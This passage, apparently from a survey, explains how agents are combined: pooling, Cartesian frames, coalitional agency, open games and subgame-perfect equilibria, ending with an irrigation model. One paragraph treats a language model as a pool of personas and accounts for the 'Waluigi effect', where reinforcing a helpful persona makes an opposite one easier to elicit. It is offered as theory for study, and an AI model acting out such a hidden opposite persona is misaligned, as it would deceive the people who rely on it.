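With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. Suppose that two members give the first outcome probabilities of x₁ and x₂, and that the pool gives it x. Member i's gain is

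(x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

and x always falls between x₁ and x₂. If the members give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains about 0.08, because the group is keener than it was on the outcome they both favour, while the member at 0.9 loses about 0.25. If the members favour different outcomes, both lose.

Even with more outcomes, some groups of agents can't all gain from joining, whatever the weights. No agent can gain by joining another that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

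It's less clear that "gain" is the right word. In the restaurant example, the first friend could choose Italian with certainty and get −0.106, which is better than anything the group offers. A member scores higher on this measure of welfare by joining a group that is more decided than the member was, but the member could have become more decided alone. The theorems are sound, but they don't show that a self-interested agent has a reason to join.

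The paper also applies the theory to language models, treating a model as a pool of personas. Suppose developers strengthen a helpful persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same. If the personas compatible with the helpful one keep their weights, a persona opposed to it must gain weight to offset the change. Lee and colleagues offer this as an account of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. They present it as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model. The conclusion also depends on overall behaviour staying nearly the same, which is not what a developer wants when the original behaviour was bad.

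### Combining what the members can do

Both of these methods merge what the members want. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) combine only what the members can do. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the result of each act in each state. In their example, a driver chooses a road, and numbers represent how much she likes each result.

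| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each column of the table is a context.

One agent can be part of another in two basic ways. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes a smaller agent with two acts and the same environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this an *additive* subagent, because adding the missing act restores the original. A member of a team is a *multiplicative* subagent, because the team's acts are combinations of its members' acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players together have four acts, one for each cell of the payoff table. Row alone has two acts, and Column's move becomes part of Row's environment, as in the Nash product.

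Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these two relations are enough to get from any agent to any of its subagents. First, the larger agent commits to a subset of its acts, and then we divide those acts among a team that includes the smaller agent. For example, a company might rule out some markets and then leave the remaining decisions to its sales department and everyone else.

This differs from the usual approach in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, where the members and the group rank the same list of alternatives. In a frame, a group can have acts that no member has. For example, neither Row nor Column can bring about mutual cooperation alone, but the pair can. Garrabrant and colleagues hope this approach will help philosophers test whether rational individuals can form irrational groups and whether irrational individuals can form rational ones, since the same standard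 of rationality would apply to individuals and groups.

The members of a frame give up nothing because a frame has no decision rule, so they don't yet have to choose. A frame can list the pair's four acts but can't predict which one the pair will take. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities for the states of the environment to future work, and they expect utilities to be easier to add. In the meantime, frames and selection functions fit together well because the frame supplies the options and contexts, and the selection function chooses among the options.

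### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo, who also worked on the pooling theory, wants a *scale-free* theory of agency, one that applies in the same way to countries, companies, people and the parts of a mind. He thinks of agents as coalitions of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. The earlier essay *Coalitional agency* approaches this idea through the question of whether AI systems would protect their existing goals.

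Ngo objects that a group maximising Harsanyi's weighted sum can give everything to one member. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. The group gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake gives the same sum, so the slightest advantage on one side could decide who gets all of it. Tossing a coin would be fair, but a maximiser of expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have good reason to back out. If the group learns its members' utilities by asking, each member also gains by exaggerating.

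Ngo would rather have the members agree on a procedure that each does best by following. In the simplest example, Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece. Bob will take the larger piece, so Alice cuts evenly. For more complex agents, he suggests prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and votes to settle values.

Arrangements like these change the game between the members but not their decision rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if the players agree on an enforceable penalty of 2 for defecting, then defecting is worth 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperating is still worth 2 and 0. Each player's argmax now returns only C, so the Nash product returns (C, C). The members keep their goals and decision rules but give up the freedom to act outside the procedure. A group that acts through a procedure need not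 have any beliefs or goals that we could state.

Critics reply that a group like this wastes resources. If members can use lotteries and a plan can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off, it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. So a group that maximises no such sum passes up an improvement that all its members would accept. One critic adds that the cake example is less damaging than it looks, because with equal weights the group would give the cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and before knowing who that was, Alice and Bob could each expect more than from an even split. If each extra slice is worth less than the last, maximising the equal-weight sum means dividing the cake evenly.

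Ngo answers that reaching the best plans usually requires putting one party in charge, and that neither member would trust the other with that power. The dispute is about whether agreements can be enforced. If members can bind themselves permanently and verify each other's goals, they have little reason to settle for less than Harsanyi's sum. Otherwise, they may need cut-and-choose, even when it wastes part of what they are dividing.

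Another critic doubts that agents need to be coalitions. A simple chess engine has a clear goal and no subagents, and a coalition that works well enough stops looking like a coalition. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but a casual observer takes it for a single jellyfish. Ngo accepts that the simplest agents may be ordinary maximisers with very narrow tasks. He expects coalitions to matter for agents that can't calculate everything and have to combine parts that understand the world in different terms.

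Agency may also work differently at different scales. The cells of a body survive or die together, so evolution favours close cooperation among them, while people in a community have partly separate fates. In Lee and colleagues' model, splitting a member into subagents need not change the group's distribution, but a group that benefits the member can still leave one of that member's subagents worse off. For example, a person might gain by joining a hard-working team while the part of that person that wants to sleep loses. Ngo calls his proposal vague and tentative, and nobody has yet proved which procedures a set of bargaining agents would settle on.

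## How are agents joined when one acts after another?

The Nash product joins agents who choose without seeing each other's choices, but often one agent sees another's choice before making its own. Suppose a company, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another company, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and can either fight a price war, which leaves both with −1, or accommodate the entrant, which gives each 1.

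The entrant applies its decision rule to a context, which here consists of a payoff for Out and a payoff for In. Out is worth 0, and In is worth −1 or 1, depending on how the incumbent would respond. The Nash product finds an agent's context by holding the other agent's choice fixed, but here the incumbent's choice can change when the entrant's does. So the modeller has to hold the incumbent's whole plan fixed and work out the entrant's context from it.

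We could still use the Nash product by treating each complete plan as a single option. The incumbent would then choose between plans such as "fight if they enter", rather than between fighting and accommodating. But we would have to rewrite its decision rule whenever what it can see changes, and the number of plans grows quickly. An agent that has two options and might observe any of ten things has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. Ghani and colleagues avoid the rewriting with *open games*, which are pieces of games that a modeller can connect to other pieces.

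### The four parts of an open game

An open game receives an observation x from the past and sends a choice y forward. An outcome r later comes back from the future, and the game passes a value s back to the past. Ghani and colleagues call s the "coutility" because it can become the utility of an earlier agent. We write the open game as G : (X, S) → (Y, R), where X, S, Y and R are the sets that x, s, y and r come from.

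In an everyday example, a person who has received a bonus gives some money to a friend who knows about champagne and asks the friend to buy a bottle. The friend sees the money (x), orders something from a shop (y), receives a bottle (r) and hands it over (s). An open game has four parts, and the table shows what each would be for the friend.

| Part | Form | For the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | a set Σ | all plans that say what to order for each sum of money |
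| Play | P(σ, x) = y | the order that plan σ gives for the sum x |
| Coplay | C(σ, x, r) = s | the bottle that the friend hands over after the shop supplies r |
| Best response | B(x, k), a set of pairs (σ, σ′) | the plans σ′ that the friend would accept, given the sum x and the shop k |

The shop k is a function from orders to bottles, so it is the friend's context. Nothing in the table refers to a particular shop. The best response part must be defined for every sum of money and every possible shop, just as a selection function must be defined for every context.

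An open game defines best responses using pairs of strategy profiles because it can contain several agents. The pair (σ, σ′) belongs to B(x, k) if each agent in the game would accept its own part of σ′ while the others play σ. A strategy profile is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself. When there is only one agent, σ makes no difference because there is nobody else to respond to.

Any agent with a selection function ε can become an open game without changing its rule. The game's strategies are all the functions from observations to options, and its play function applies the chosen strategy to the observation. The game accepts strategy σ′ after observation x if σ′(x) is in ε(k). Its coplay function returns nothing, because in this theory agents only choose, and separate functions pass values back. The friend is therefore two components, an agent who picks the order and a function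 that delivers the bottle.

A payoff table is also an open game, with a single strategy that is always acceptable. Ghani and colleagues define it this way so that a strategy profile fails to be an equilibrium only when some player would rather do something else.

### Passing a context back

Suppose open game G comes first and H second. They fit together if H observes what G chooses and passes back the kind of outcome that the agents in G care about. A strategy for the joined game is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. To play it, we run σ on the observation x to get a choice y, then run τ on y.

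To find the best responses, we test each component in its own situation. H observes P_G(σ, x), which is what G actually does, and it faces the same context k as the joined game. G observes x and faces a new context,

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

Read from the inside out, the formula starts with any choice y that G might make. After seeing y, H would respond with P_H(τ, y). Putting this response into k gives the outcome, and H's coplay gives what H would pass back. Repeating this for every y gives G's context.

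In the champagne example, suppose you can give your friend £20 or £40. Your friend plans to order cava with £20 and champagne with £40, and the shop stocks both, so k′(£20) is cava and k′(£40) is champagne. If the modeller changes only the shop, so that it runs out of champagne and sends cava instead, the formula for k′ gives cava for both sums, and you have no reason to hand over the extra £20.

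The pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if both components pass:

- σ′ is a best response to σ in G, with observation x and context k′.
- τ′ is a best response to τ in H, with observation P_G(σ, x) and context k.

The joined game has its own coplay, which passes an outcome from the future back through H and then through G. It is therefore another open game, and the modeller can connect it to further pieces.

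For simultaneous play, the modeller puts two open games side by side. Each keeps its own observation, and each faces a context that holds the other's strategy fixed:

k₁(y₁) = the first part of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂))

k₂(y₂) = the second part of k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂).

If both components are single agents with nothing to observe, this is the Nash product.

Ghani and colleagues prove that the two rules reproduce ordinary game theory in two large classes of games. The first theorem shows that putting any number of maximisers side by side gives the strategy profiles and best responses of the usual simultaneous game, whatever the payoffs. The second gives the same result for sequential games in which each player moves once, sees every earlier move, and has the same options whatever the earlier players did. Both theorems concern definite choices. Chance, private information and repeated play need additional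 mathematics.

Having the same best responses is a stronger requirement than having the same equilibria, because it also covers how players would respond at profiles that are not equilibria. Even so, games with different numbers of players can meet it. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to every profile is (D, D). A single agent with four options worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 always has the fourth option as its best response. If we relabel the strategies, the two games have identical best responses, and Ghani and colleagues' construction treats them as the same game. They regard this as a side effect of ignoring how strategies are labelled, and point to a more elaborate version of the theory that avoids it.

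### The entry game

The market entry game does not quite fit the second theorem because, as Hedges notes, the incumbent has nothing to decide if the entrant stays out. We can fix this by letting the incumbent also make a choice after Out that doesn't affect the payoffs. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

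The game needs two decisions, one for each company, and this payoff table. It also needs a component that copies the entrant's move, because both the incumbent and the payoff table have to receive it, and basic sequential composition passes a choice only to the next component.

Let τ be the incumbent's plan, and let q₁ and q₂ be the two companies' payoffs. The context passed back to the entrant is then

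k′(x) = q₁(x, τ(x)),

and the incumbent's context is q₂(x, –), where x is the move that the entrant actually makes. Only the incumbent's planned response to In can affect anyone's payoff, so there are two cases.

| Incumbent's plan if the entrant comes in | Entrant's context | Entrant's choice | Incumbent's context after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Out 0, In −1 | Out | Fight 2, Accommodate 2 |
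| Accommodate | Out 0, In 1 | In | Fight −1, Accommodate 1 |

In both rows, the incumbent's planned action is in its argmax. If neither company randomizes, the game therefore has two equilibrium outcomes. Either the entrant stays out and the payoffs are (0, 2), or it enters, the incumbent accommodates it, and each company gets 1.

The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out depends on what game theorists call a non-credible threat. The incumbent plans to fight if the entrant comes in, but fighting would then give it −1 when it could have 1. The equilibrium survives because the sequential rule checks the incumbent's plan only at the observation that arises in play. When the entrant stays out, that observation is Out, where both of the incumbent's options are worth 2. The rule therefore does not check the incumbent's planned response to In, even though the entrant's context depends on that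 response.

Threats like this can support many different outcomes in equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of £10 in whole pounds, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer below £7. The proposer's best choice is then to offer £7, which the responder is willing to accept, so this is an equilibrium. The same argument works with any other whole number of pounds from 0 to 10, so every division is an equilibrium outcome.

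In the forum discussion *subgame perfect equilibrium for open games*, Piedeleu (2021) suggested that under this rule the later player "might as well have played simultaneously", because the equilibria would be the same. This is true of the outcomes in the entry game, where the payoff table gives the same two outcomes if neither company sees the other's move.

Letting one player see the other's move can change a game's equilibria, as Matching Pennies shows. When the players move at the same time, the game has no equilibrium in which each player definitely picks one side. If the matcher sees the other coin first and plans to copy it, the matcher always wins. The other player gets 0 from heads or tails, so neither choice is better, and the game now has two equilibria, one for each side of the coin. Hedges replied to Piedeleu that a strategy can depend only on what an agent has been able to observe.

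### Backward induction

Game theorists usually deal with empty threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, not just in the game as a whole. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards, even if the players never reach that point. Where players have private information, a subgame also must not separate situations that a player cannot tell apart. A strategy profile that meets this requirement is called a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* credits the concept to Reinhard Selten (1965).

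In the subgame after the entrant comes in, only the incumbent moves, and it does better by accommodating than by fighting. It would therefore not carry out a threat to fight, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is In followed by Accommodate. In the ultimatum game, subgame perfection requires the responder to accept any offer above zero. The proposer then keeps £10 if the responder would also accept an offer of zero, and £9 otherwise, so only two of the eleven divisions are subgame-perfect outcomes.

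The standard way to find these equilibria is *backward induction*, which starts with the last mover and works back. Escardó and Oliva's product of selection functions does this for rules that return exactly one option. If ε is the rule of the agent who moves first, δ is the rule of the agent who moves second, and k gives the outcome of each pair of moves, the product returns (a, b(a)), where

b(x) = δ(k(x, –)) and a = ε(k(–, b(–))).

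For every move x, we find the second agent's response b(x) by applying δ to the context that agent would face after x. We then substitute these responses into k to get the first agent's context, and apply ε to it to get the first agent's move. In the entry game, b(In) is Accommodate, so the entrant compares 0 for Out with 1 for In and chooses In. The product returns (In, Accommodate). The incumbent's response to Out depends on how its rule breaks ties, but does not affect the result.

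The sequential rule for open games takes a proposed plan and checks it only at the points that play reaches. Escardó and Oliva's product instead uses the agent's rule to work out the plan at every point that play could reach, which rules out threats that the agent would not want to carry out.

The order of the agents matters, unlike in the Nash product. Suppose the incumbent moves first and can commit to fighting or accommodating before the entrant decides. The entrant stays out if the incumbent commits to fighting, which gives the incumbent 2, and comes in if it commits to accommodating, which gives the incumbent 1. Backward induction now returns Fight followed by Out. The payoffs and decision rules are the same as before, but the threat to fight, which was empty when the incumbent moved second, is now credible because the incumbent commits to it before the entrant decides.

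Hedges proves that, for any finite number of players, the product returns the moves played in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. He calls this the "fundamental theorem of higher order game theory". *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012) notes that the product also appears in backtracking, which searches for solutions by undoing choices that fail.

The restriction to one option per rule is a serious limitation, because the rules that the Nash product joins can return several. Suppose the incumbent gets 1 whether it fights or accommodates after entry. A set-valued rule returns both responses, so the entrant could get either −1 or 1 by coming in and no longer has a single number to compare with the 0 it gets by staying out. If it judges each option by its worst result, it will stay out, but there is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the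 incumbent accommodates and the entrant comes in. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) proves that the product for set-valued rules does not give the subgame-perfect equilibria in general, and includes examples in which the product uses rules that pick an option even though some alternative is better in every case. *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory* (Bolt, 2019) also reports a negative result for set-valued rules.

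### Why open games allow empty threats

An early version of the theory of open games included the stricter test. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) required the second component's strategy to be acceptable after every choice the first component could make. In the entry game, the incumbent's plan must therefore be acceptable after both Out and In. Fight is not acceptable after In, so only the outcome with accommodation remains.

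This rule causes trouble when it is combined with simultaneous play. Suppose there are two separate markets, each with its own entrant and incumbent, and each incumbent sees only the entrant in its own market. We can join each entrant to its incumbent and then put the two markets side by side. Or we can put the two entrants side by side, do the same with the two incumbents, and then join the pair of entrants to the pair of incumbents. Both methods describe the same situation, so they should give the same equilibria.

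Under the strict rule, building the game market by market can give different equilibria from building it stage by stage. If we build market by market, each incumbent needs a plan that is acceptable after either move by its own entrant. If we build stage by stage, the plan must also be acceptable whatever the entrant in the other market does, even though the incumbent cannot see that entrant. When an incumbent's profit depends on both markets, a plan can meet the first requirement but not the second. The weaker rule gives the same equilibria either way.

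Hedges at first claimed in his thesis that the strict rule worked with simultaneous play, but his examiners noticed that he had left out the check. He came to think the strict rule was wrong, and the theory he and his colleagues later published uses the weaker one. The strict rule also requires a test for every strategy of the first component, and his prototype software never used it.

Researchers have tried several other ways to get subgame-perfect equilibria. Hedges's thesis suggests giving open games a fifth part, a list of subgames that grows as the modeller joins the pieces. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) adds a separate operation on games. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) uses maps between open games to define a kind of solution that covers both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, and illustrates it with the market entry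 game. When Piedeleu raised the question in 2021, Hedges said it was "kind of embarrassing how difficult this turns out to be", but that the problem was more or less solved. A modeller who uses only the basic rule for joining games still has to check for empty threats separately.

### Reading the diagrams

The formulas get long even for small games, so people who work with open games usually draw the games as *string diagrams*. Each component is a node, and each wire carries one kind of value. In Ghani and colleagues' diagrams, time runs from left to right. Observations and choices travel forwards along the wires, while outcomes travel backwards. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes the backward wires as counterfactual reasoning that flows from the future to the present.

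In these diagrams, an agent is a node with an observation wire coming in from the left, a choice wire going out to the right, and an outcome wire coming back in from the right. Joining two pieces end to end means sequential play, and putting them side by side means simultaneous play. In the diagram of the entry game, the entrant's choice wire splits in two, with one branch going to the incumbent and the other to the payoff table. The incumbent's choice wire also goes to the payoff table. A payoff wire then runs from the table back to each company.

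A diagram shows what each agent knows and cares about, but not the payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes have the same diagram, with different tables inside the payoff node. A diagram also shows where a modeller can draw a box around several components and treat them as one, keeping track of only the wires that cross the box's edge.

Hedges and colleagues use boxes to compare models of competition. Suppose two companies sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. The modeller puts the calculation of profits in a box. If the companies choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. To let one company move first, the modeller keeps the box and adds a wire that carries its quantity to the other company. The follower's best plan is to make half of 12 − y units when the leader makes y.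 The context passed back to the leader is therefore

k′(y) = y(12 − y)/2,

which is highest at 6 units. The leader earns 18, and the follower makes 3 units and earns 9. (Under the weaker sequential rule there are other equilibria too, in which the follower threatens to flood the market.)

A fixed cost can also be replaced by another agent's decision. Suppose the two companies again choose at the same time, but must now buy a part for each unit from a single supplier, which sets the price p. In equilibrium, each company makes (12 − p)/3 units. The supplier's context is then the function that gives its income at each price, 2p(12 − p)/3, which is highest when p is 6. The supplier can maximise this function like any other, without a special rule for dealing with two competitors. The cost of the part appears in each company's profit calculation in the same place as the fixed cost did.

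These diagrams are as exact as the formulas. Ghani and colleagues cite a theorem that moving a diagram's parts around doesn't change its meaning, as long as the connections stay the same and no backward wire turns round to run forwards. Forward wires may turn round to run backwards, as the payoff wires do in the entry game.

The permitted bend is an open game with a single strategy. It observes a value x, and its coplay returns the same x, so a payoff produced by the rules of the game becomes the payoff an earlier agent reasons about. Hedges explains that this bend is the only reason coplay depends on the observation.

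The forbidden bend would take a value from the future and send it forward as something agents can observe now. No open game with a single strategy can do this, because the play function P(σ, x) depends only on the strategy and on what came before. An agent can reason about what would follow each of its choices, but it cannot observe the result before choosing.

The nearest substitute is an agent who predicts the future value. In *The algebra of predicting agents*, Bolt, Hedges and Winschel (2018) give this agent the fix rule, so that it accepts a prediction only if the prediction turns out to be true. In equilibrium, the value it sends forward is the value that later comes back, as the forbidden bend would require. The two can differ away from equilibrium, which matters because players choose by considering what would happen if they did something else.

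Matching Pennies shows the difference. The game has two equilibria in definite choices when the matcher sees the other player's coin, but none when the matcher sees only a prediction of it. In an equilibrium, the prediction would have to be correct, and the matcher would show the predicted side. But the other player, who wants the coins to differ, would then gain by switching, because the prediction and the matcher's coin would stay the same.

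## What if agents randomise, hold private information or act more than once?

Matching Pennies has an equilibrium once players can randomise, but the first version of open games did not allow random choices. Ghani and colleagues acknowledged this, and also left private information and repeated games for later work. Researchers later noticed that the theory represented decisions but not players, so a modeller could not specify that the same person made two decisions.

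Later papers deal with all of these gaps. Their agents can still be maximisers, but they choose between different options and face different contexts.

### Randomising and private information

Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2019), in *Bayesian open games*, found that making strategies and outcomes random without changing anything else fails in two places.

Randomising causes a problem with coplay, the part of an open game that passes consequences back. When two games are joined, coplay recalculates the first agent's choice to work out what to return. This works if the choice is definite, but a random choice can come out differently the second time. Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to give your friend £20 or £40 for champagne. The toss in the play function might give £40 and the toss in coplay £20, so your change would be worked out from the wrong amount. Bolt and colleagues fix this by having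 the play function keep a private record of what happened, which coplay uses instead of recalculating the choice.

The second is the context, which in the original theory consists of an observation x and a function k from choices to outcomes. Suppose Beth and Carl both see the same coin toss, and each calls out the side they saw. Ann sees nothing and bets on whether their calls will match. If the modeller joins Beth to Carl first and then adds Ann, a bet on a match always wins. If the modeller joins Ann to Beth first and then adds Carl, the simple approach keeps only the fact that Carl sees heads half the time. It loses the connection between what he sees and what Beth sees, so the same bet appears to win only half the time. The result now depends on the order of joining, which must not happen in a compositional theory.

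Bolt and colleagues therefore give the context three parts:

- a set Θ of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe
- a joint probability distribution p over hidden states and observations
- a function k(θ, y) that gives the outcome, possibly random, of choosing y in hidden state θ.

When the modeller considers only Ann and Beth, what Carl saw becomes part of the hidden state and remains connected to what Beth saw.

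A maximising agent now updates its beliefs after each observation x and chooses an option y with the highest expected payoff,

Σ p(θ | x) k(θ, y), summed over the hidden states θ.

In Bolt and colleagues' example, two coins are biased the same way, and each lands on its favoured side 75% of the time. The bias is equally likely to be towards heads or tails. An agent tosses one coin and then predicts the result of the other, which someone has tossed in secret. If hers shows heads, there is a 75% chance that both coins favour heads, so the chance that the secret coin shows heads is

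0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 5/8.

So she should predict heads. Without the joint distribution, she would know only that the secret coin shows heads half the time, and would be indifferent between predicting heads and tails.

The same definition covers private information. In the 1960s, Harsanyi proposed treating a player's private information as the result of a chance event that only that player has seen. For example, suppose a used-car dealer knows whether a car is good, while the buyer thinks good and bad are equally likely. A good car is worth £8,000 to the buyer and £6,000 to the dealer, and a bad one is worth £2,000 to the buyer and £1,000 to the dealer. The price is fixed at £4,000. If the dealer offers the car whether or not it is good, the buyer accepts, because the car is worth £5,000 to the buyer on average. If the dealer offers it only when it is bad, the buyer knows that an offered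 car is worth £2,000, so the buyer's argmax returns "refuse". The dealer's plan affects the buyer's context by changing what the buyer can infer from an offer.

Bolt and colleagues show that placing such agents side by side reproduces the standard theory of games with private information, known as Bayesian games. The equilibria now include the one in Matching Pennies where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. All agents must still start from the same, correct probabilities. The test also checks an agent's plan only at observations that have a positive probability, so again it doesn't rule out empty threats.

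### One player, several decisions

Suppose a company is designing a phone and a charger. Each can use the old connector or the new one, and the table gives the company's profit.

| | Old charger | New charger |
|---|---|---|
| **Old phone socket** | 1 | 0 |
| **New phone socket** | 0 | 2 |

In the original theory, each decision is a separate agent. If both agents receive the company's profit and maximise it, the old socket with the old charger is an equilibrium, because changing either one alone reduces the profit from 1 to 0. The company as a whole would reject this design, since it can change both and get 2.

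For maximisers, splitting a player up in this way can add equilibria but never remove any, because a player that can't gain by any change of plan can't gain by changing a single decision. Whether the extra equilibria are mistakes depends on the company. If two departments actually choose without talking to each other, they could get stuck with the old connector.

*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with three decisions. One strategy profile is an equilibrium when a different player makes each decision, but not when the same player makes two of them, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

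Their solution, which they share with Capucci and colleagues' paper on categorical cybernetics, is to separate the players from what they call the *arena*. The arena contains the decisions, the order in which they happen, who observes what, and the rewards that come back. It contains no goals. The modeller builds a game in three steps:

1. Join the pieces of the arena, in sequence or side by side.
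2. Assign the decisions to players. A player with several decisions has one strategy that covers them all.
3. Give each player a selection function, and combine these with the Nash product.

For the phone company, argmax now compares all four designs and returns only the new socket with the new charger. The Prisoner's Dilemma also needs just one arena, whether two players make one choice each or one player makes both.

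The modeller can also connect the players to the arena in other ways. Adding two players' rewards before they reach the selection function models a coalition that shares its profits. Copying one choice to several places in the arena forces a player to do the same thing in each. Capucci and colleagues' cybernetics paper uses copying to describe a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. The discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once for each kind of image, and copying its parameters to both places makes it a single player.

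Copying also helps with *extensive-form games*, the standard way to describe games with several moves. Such a game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player and each path ends with a payoff for everyone. Capucci and colleagues translate the tree by turning each branching point into a decision, followed by a new operator that continues the game along the chosen branch. Players need a plan for every branch but receive a reward from only one. Different branches can therefore contain different decisions, so the market entry game no longer needs a dummy choice for the incumbent after the entrant stays out.

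When a player can't tell some points in the tree apart, the modeller first builds the arena as if everyone could see everything, then applies a single choice to all the points that look the same to that player. In Matching Pennies, the matcher has one decision after heads and another after tails. If the matcher can't see the other coin, the two decisions must be the same, so the matcher can't plan to copy the other player. Capucci and colleagues prove that the translated game has the same Nash equilibria as the original tree, with or without hidden moves. The theorem covers only non-random choices, and they leave subgame-perfect equilibria and infinite trees to future work.

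A drawback of this approach is that the modeller must choose the selection functions last, because a rule for each of two decisions does not determine a rule for both together. Argmax is easy to extend, since a maximiser with more decisions just maximises over more plans. But a satisficer that compares each socket with the old socket, and each charger with the old charger, would need a new anchor for complete designs. So a player's rule stays fixed when other players join the game, but may need extending when the player takes on another decision.

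### Playing again

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, cooperation is an equilibrium because each player plans to defect forever once the other defects. The other player's plan changes Row's context, because Row's payoff from each move now includes the payoffs from later rounds that the move would lead to. Row's argmax therefore returns C instead of D.

If Column always defects instead, Row's move doesn't affect later rounds. With the same nine-tenths chance of another round, Row expects a total of at most 9 if it cooperates in this round and 10 if it defects, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

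If the one-round game is simply joined to itself, a strategy is one fixed move per round, so players cannot react to earlier moves and the cooperative equilibrium does not arise. Ghani and colleagues, in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, add an operation that gives the players a separate strategy for each possible history of play. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible results, so in a two-round match each player needs one opening move and four replies. Each of these five choices is between two moves, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 strategies.

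For endless repetition, they use the fact that an infinitely repeated game is one round followed by another infinitely repeated game for each possible result. A strategy gives a move for every finite history. It is acceptable if it passes two tests:

- The first move is acceptable, given how play would continue after each alternative.
- After every possible first round, including ones that the strategy would never produce, the rest of the strategy is acceptable in the game that remains.

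The second test uses the word being defined, so Ghani and colleagues take the largest collection of strategies that satisfies both tests.

These tests are stricter than Nash equilibrium about threats. Suppose both players plan to cooperate until *the other* defects. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the second test. If Row defects once by mistake, Column will defect from then on. Row's plan is still to cooperate in the next round, because Column has not defected yet, but Row would do better to defect. The plan passes if we change it to "cooperate until *either* of us defects".

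Ghani and colleagues let the modeller use any function from infinite histories to payoffs, rather than fixing how payoffs from different rounds add up. This allows some odd results. Suppose a single agent can work or rest each day, and gets 1 if it works on infinitely many days and 0 otherwise. The plan "always rest" passes both tests because working on any one day makes no difference, yet the agent could get 1 by always working. This is the phone company's problem spread over infinitely many decisions. It does not arise when later rounds count for less and less, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Ghani and colleagues say that they still need to make the link to subgame-perfect equilibrium explicit. They also restrict the theory to games without observations from outside, in which coplay returns payoffs unchanged.

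*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) built on an idea from Bayesian open games to define contexts for processes that interact repeatedly with their environment.

### Software and institutions

Ghani and colleagues developed open games alongside a prototype in the programming language Haskell, because analysing non-trivial games by hand is slow and error-prone. In the later software, a modeller writes each piece of a game as a module, connects the modules and proposes a strategy profile. The program lists every player who could do better, with that player's best move and its payoff. If the list is empty, the profile is an equilibrium.

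*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study irrigation in Nepal. Farmers there share a channel, and those upstream can leave too little water for those downstream. The simplest model has three farmers and 10 units of water. Each farmer can open the gate a crack and take 2 units, or flood the field and take 5. The modeller writes one farmer module and uses it three times, passing the remaining water from each farmer to the next.

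If all three open their gates a crack, the program reports that each would rather flood and get 5. If all three flood, it returns an empty list. It also returns one if the first two flood and the third opens the gate a crack, because no water is left and the third farmer's choice makes no difference.

Frey and colleagues then added a monitor, who can work at a cost of 1 or shirk. A working monitor receives a fifth of the water each farmer takes, and a farmer who floods loses a further 70% of the water they took. Taking 2 units then leaves a farmer with 1.6, while taking 5 leaves 0.5. When every farmer complies, the monitor earns 1.2 for a cost of 1, so working is barely worthwhile. The program's output confirms that this is an equilibrium. It also shows that the old outcome is no longer stable, since a monitor who shirks while everyone floods would do better to work.

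Frey and colleagues tried many such variations and found that no single mechanism could make equal sharing the only equilibrium. The designs that achieved this combined several incentives. The result applies to one season, but real farmers meet every year.

They acknowledge that, broadly construed, "classical game theory has no formal limitation that compositional game theory overcomes". The approach does not introduce a new kind of equilibrium or a faster way to find the old ones, and a large game can still have hundreds of equilibria.

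The modeller gains a better way to write games down and change them. With the monitor included, the irrigation game's payoff table has 16 cells, and changing the cost of monitoring means editing eight of them, but only one number in the program. If the farmers take turns as monitor, no single payoff table can represent the game, but the modeller can still reuse the farmer module. The benefit should grow with the size of the game, but the irrigation models have at most five players, so they are weak evidence about large systems.

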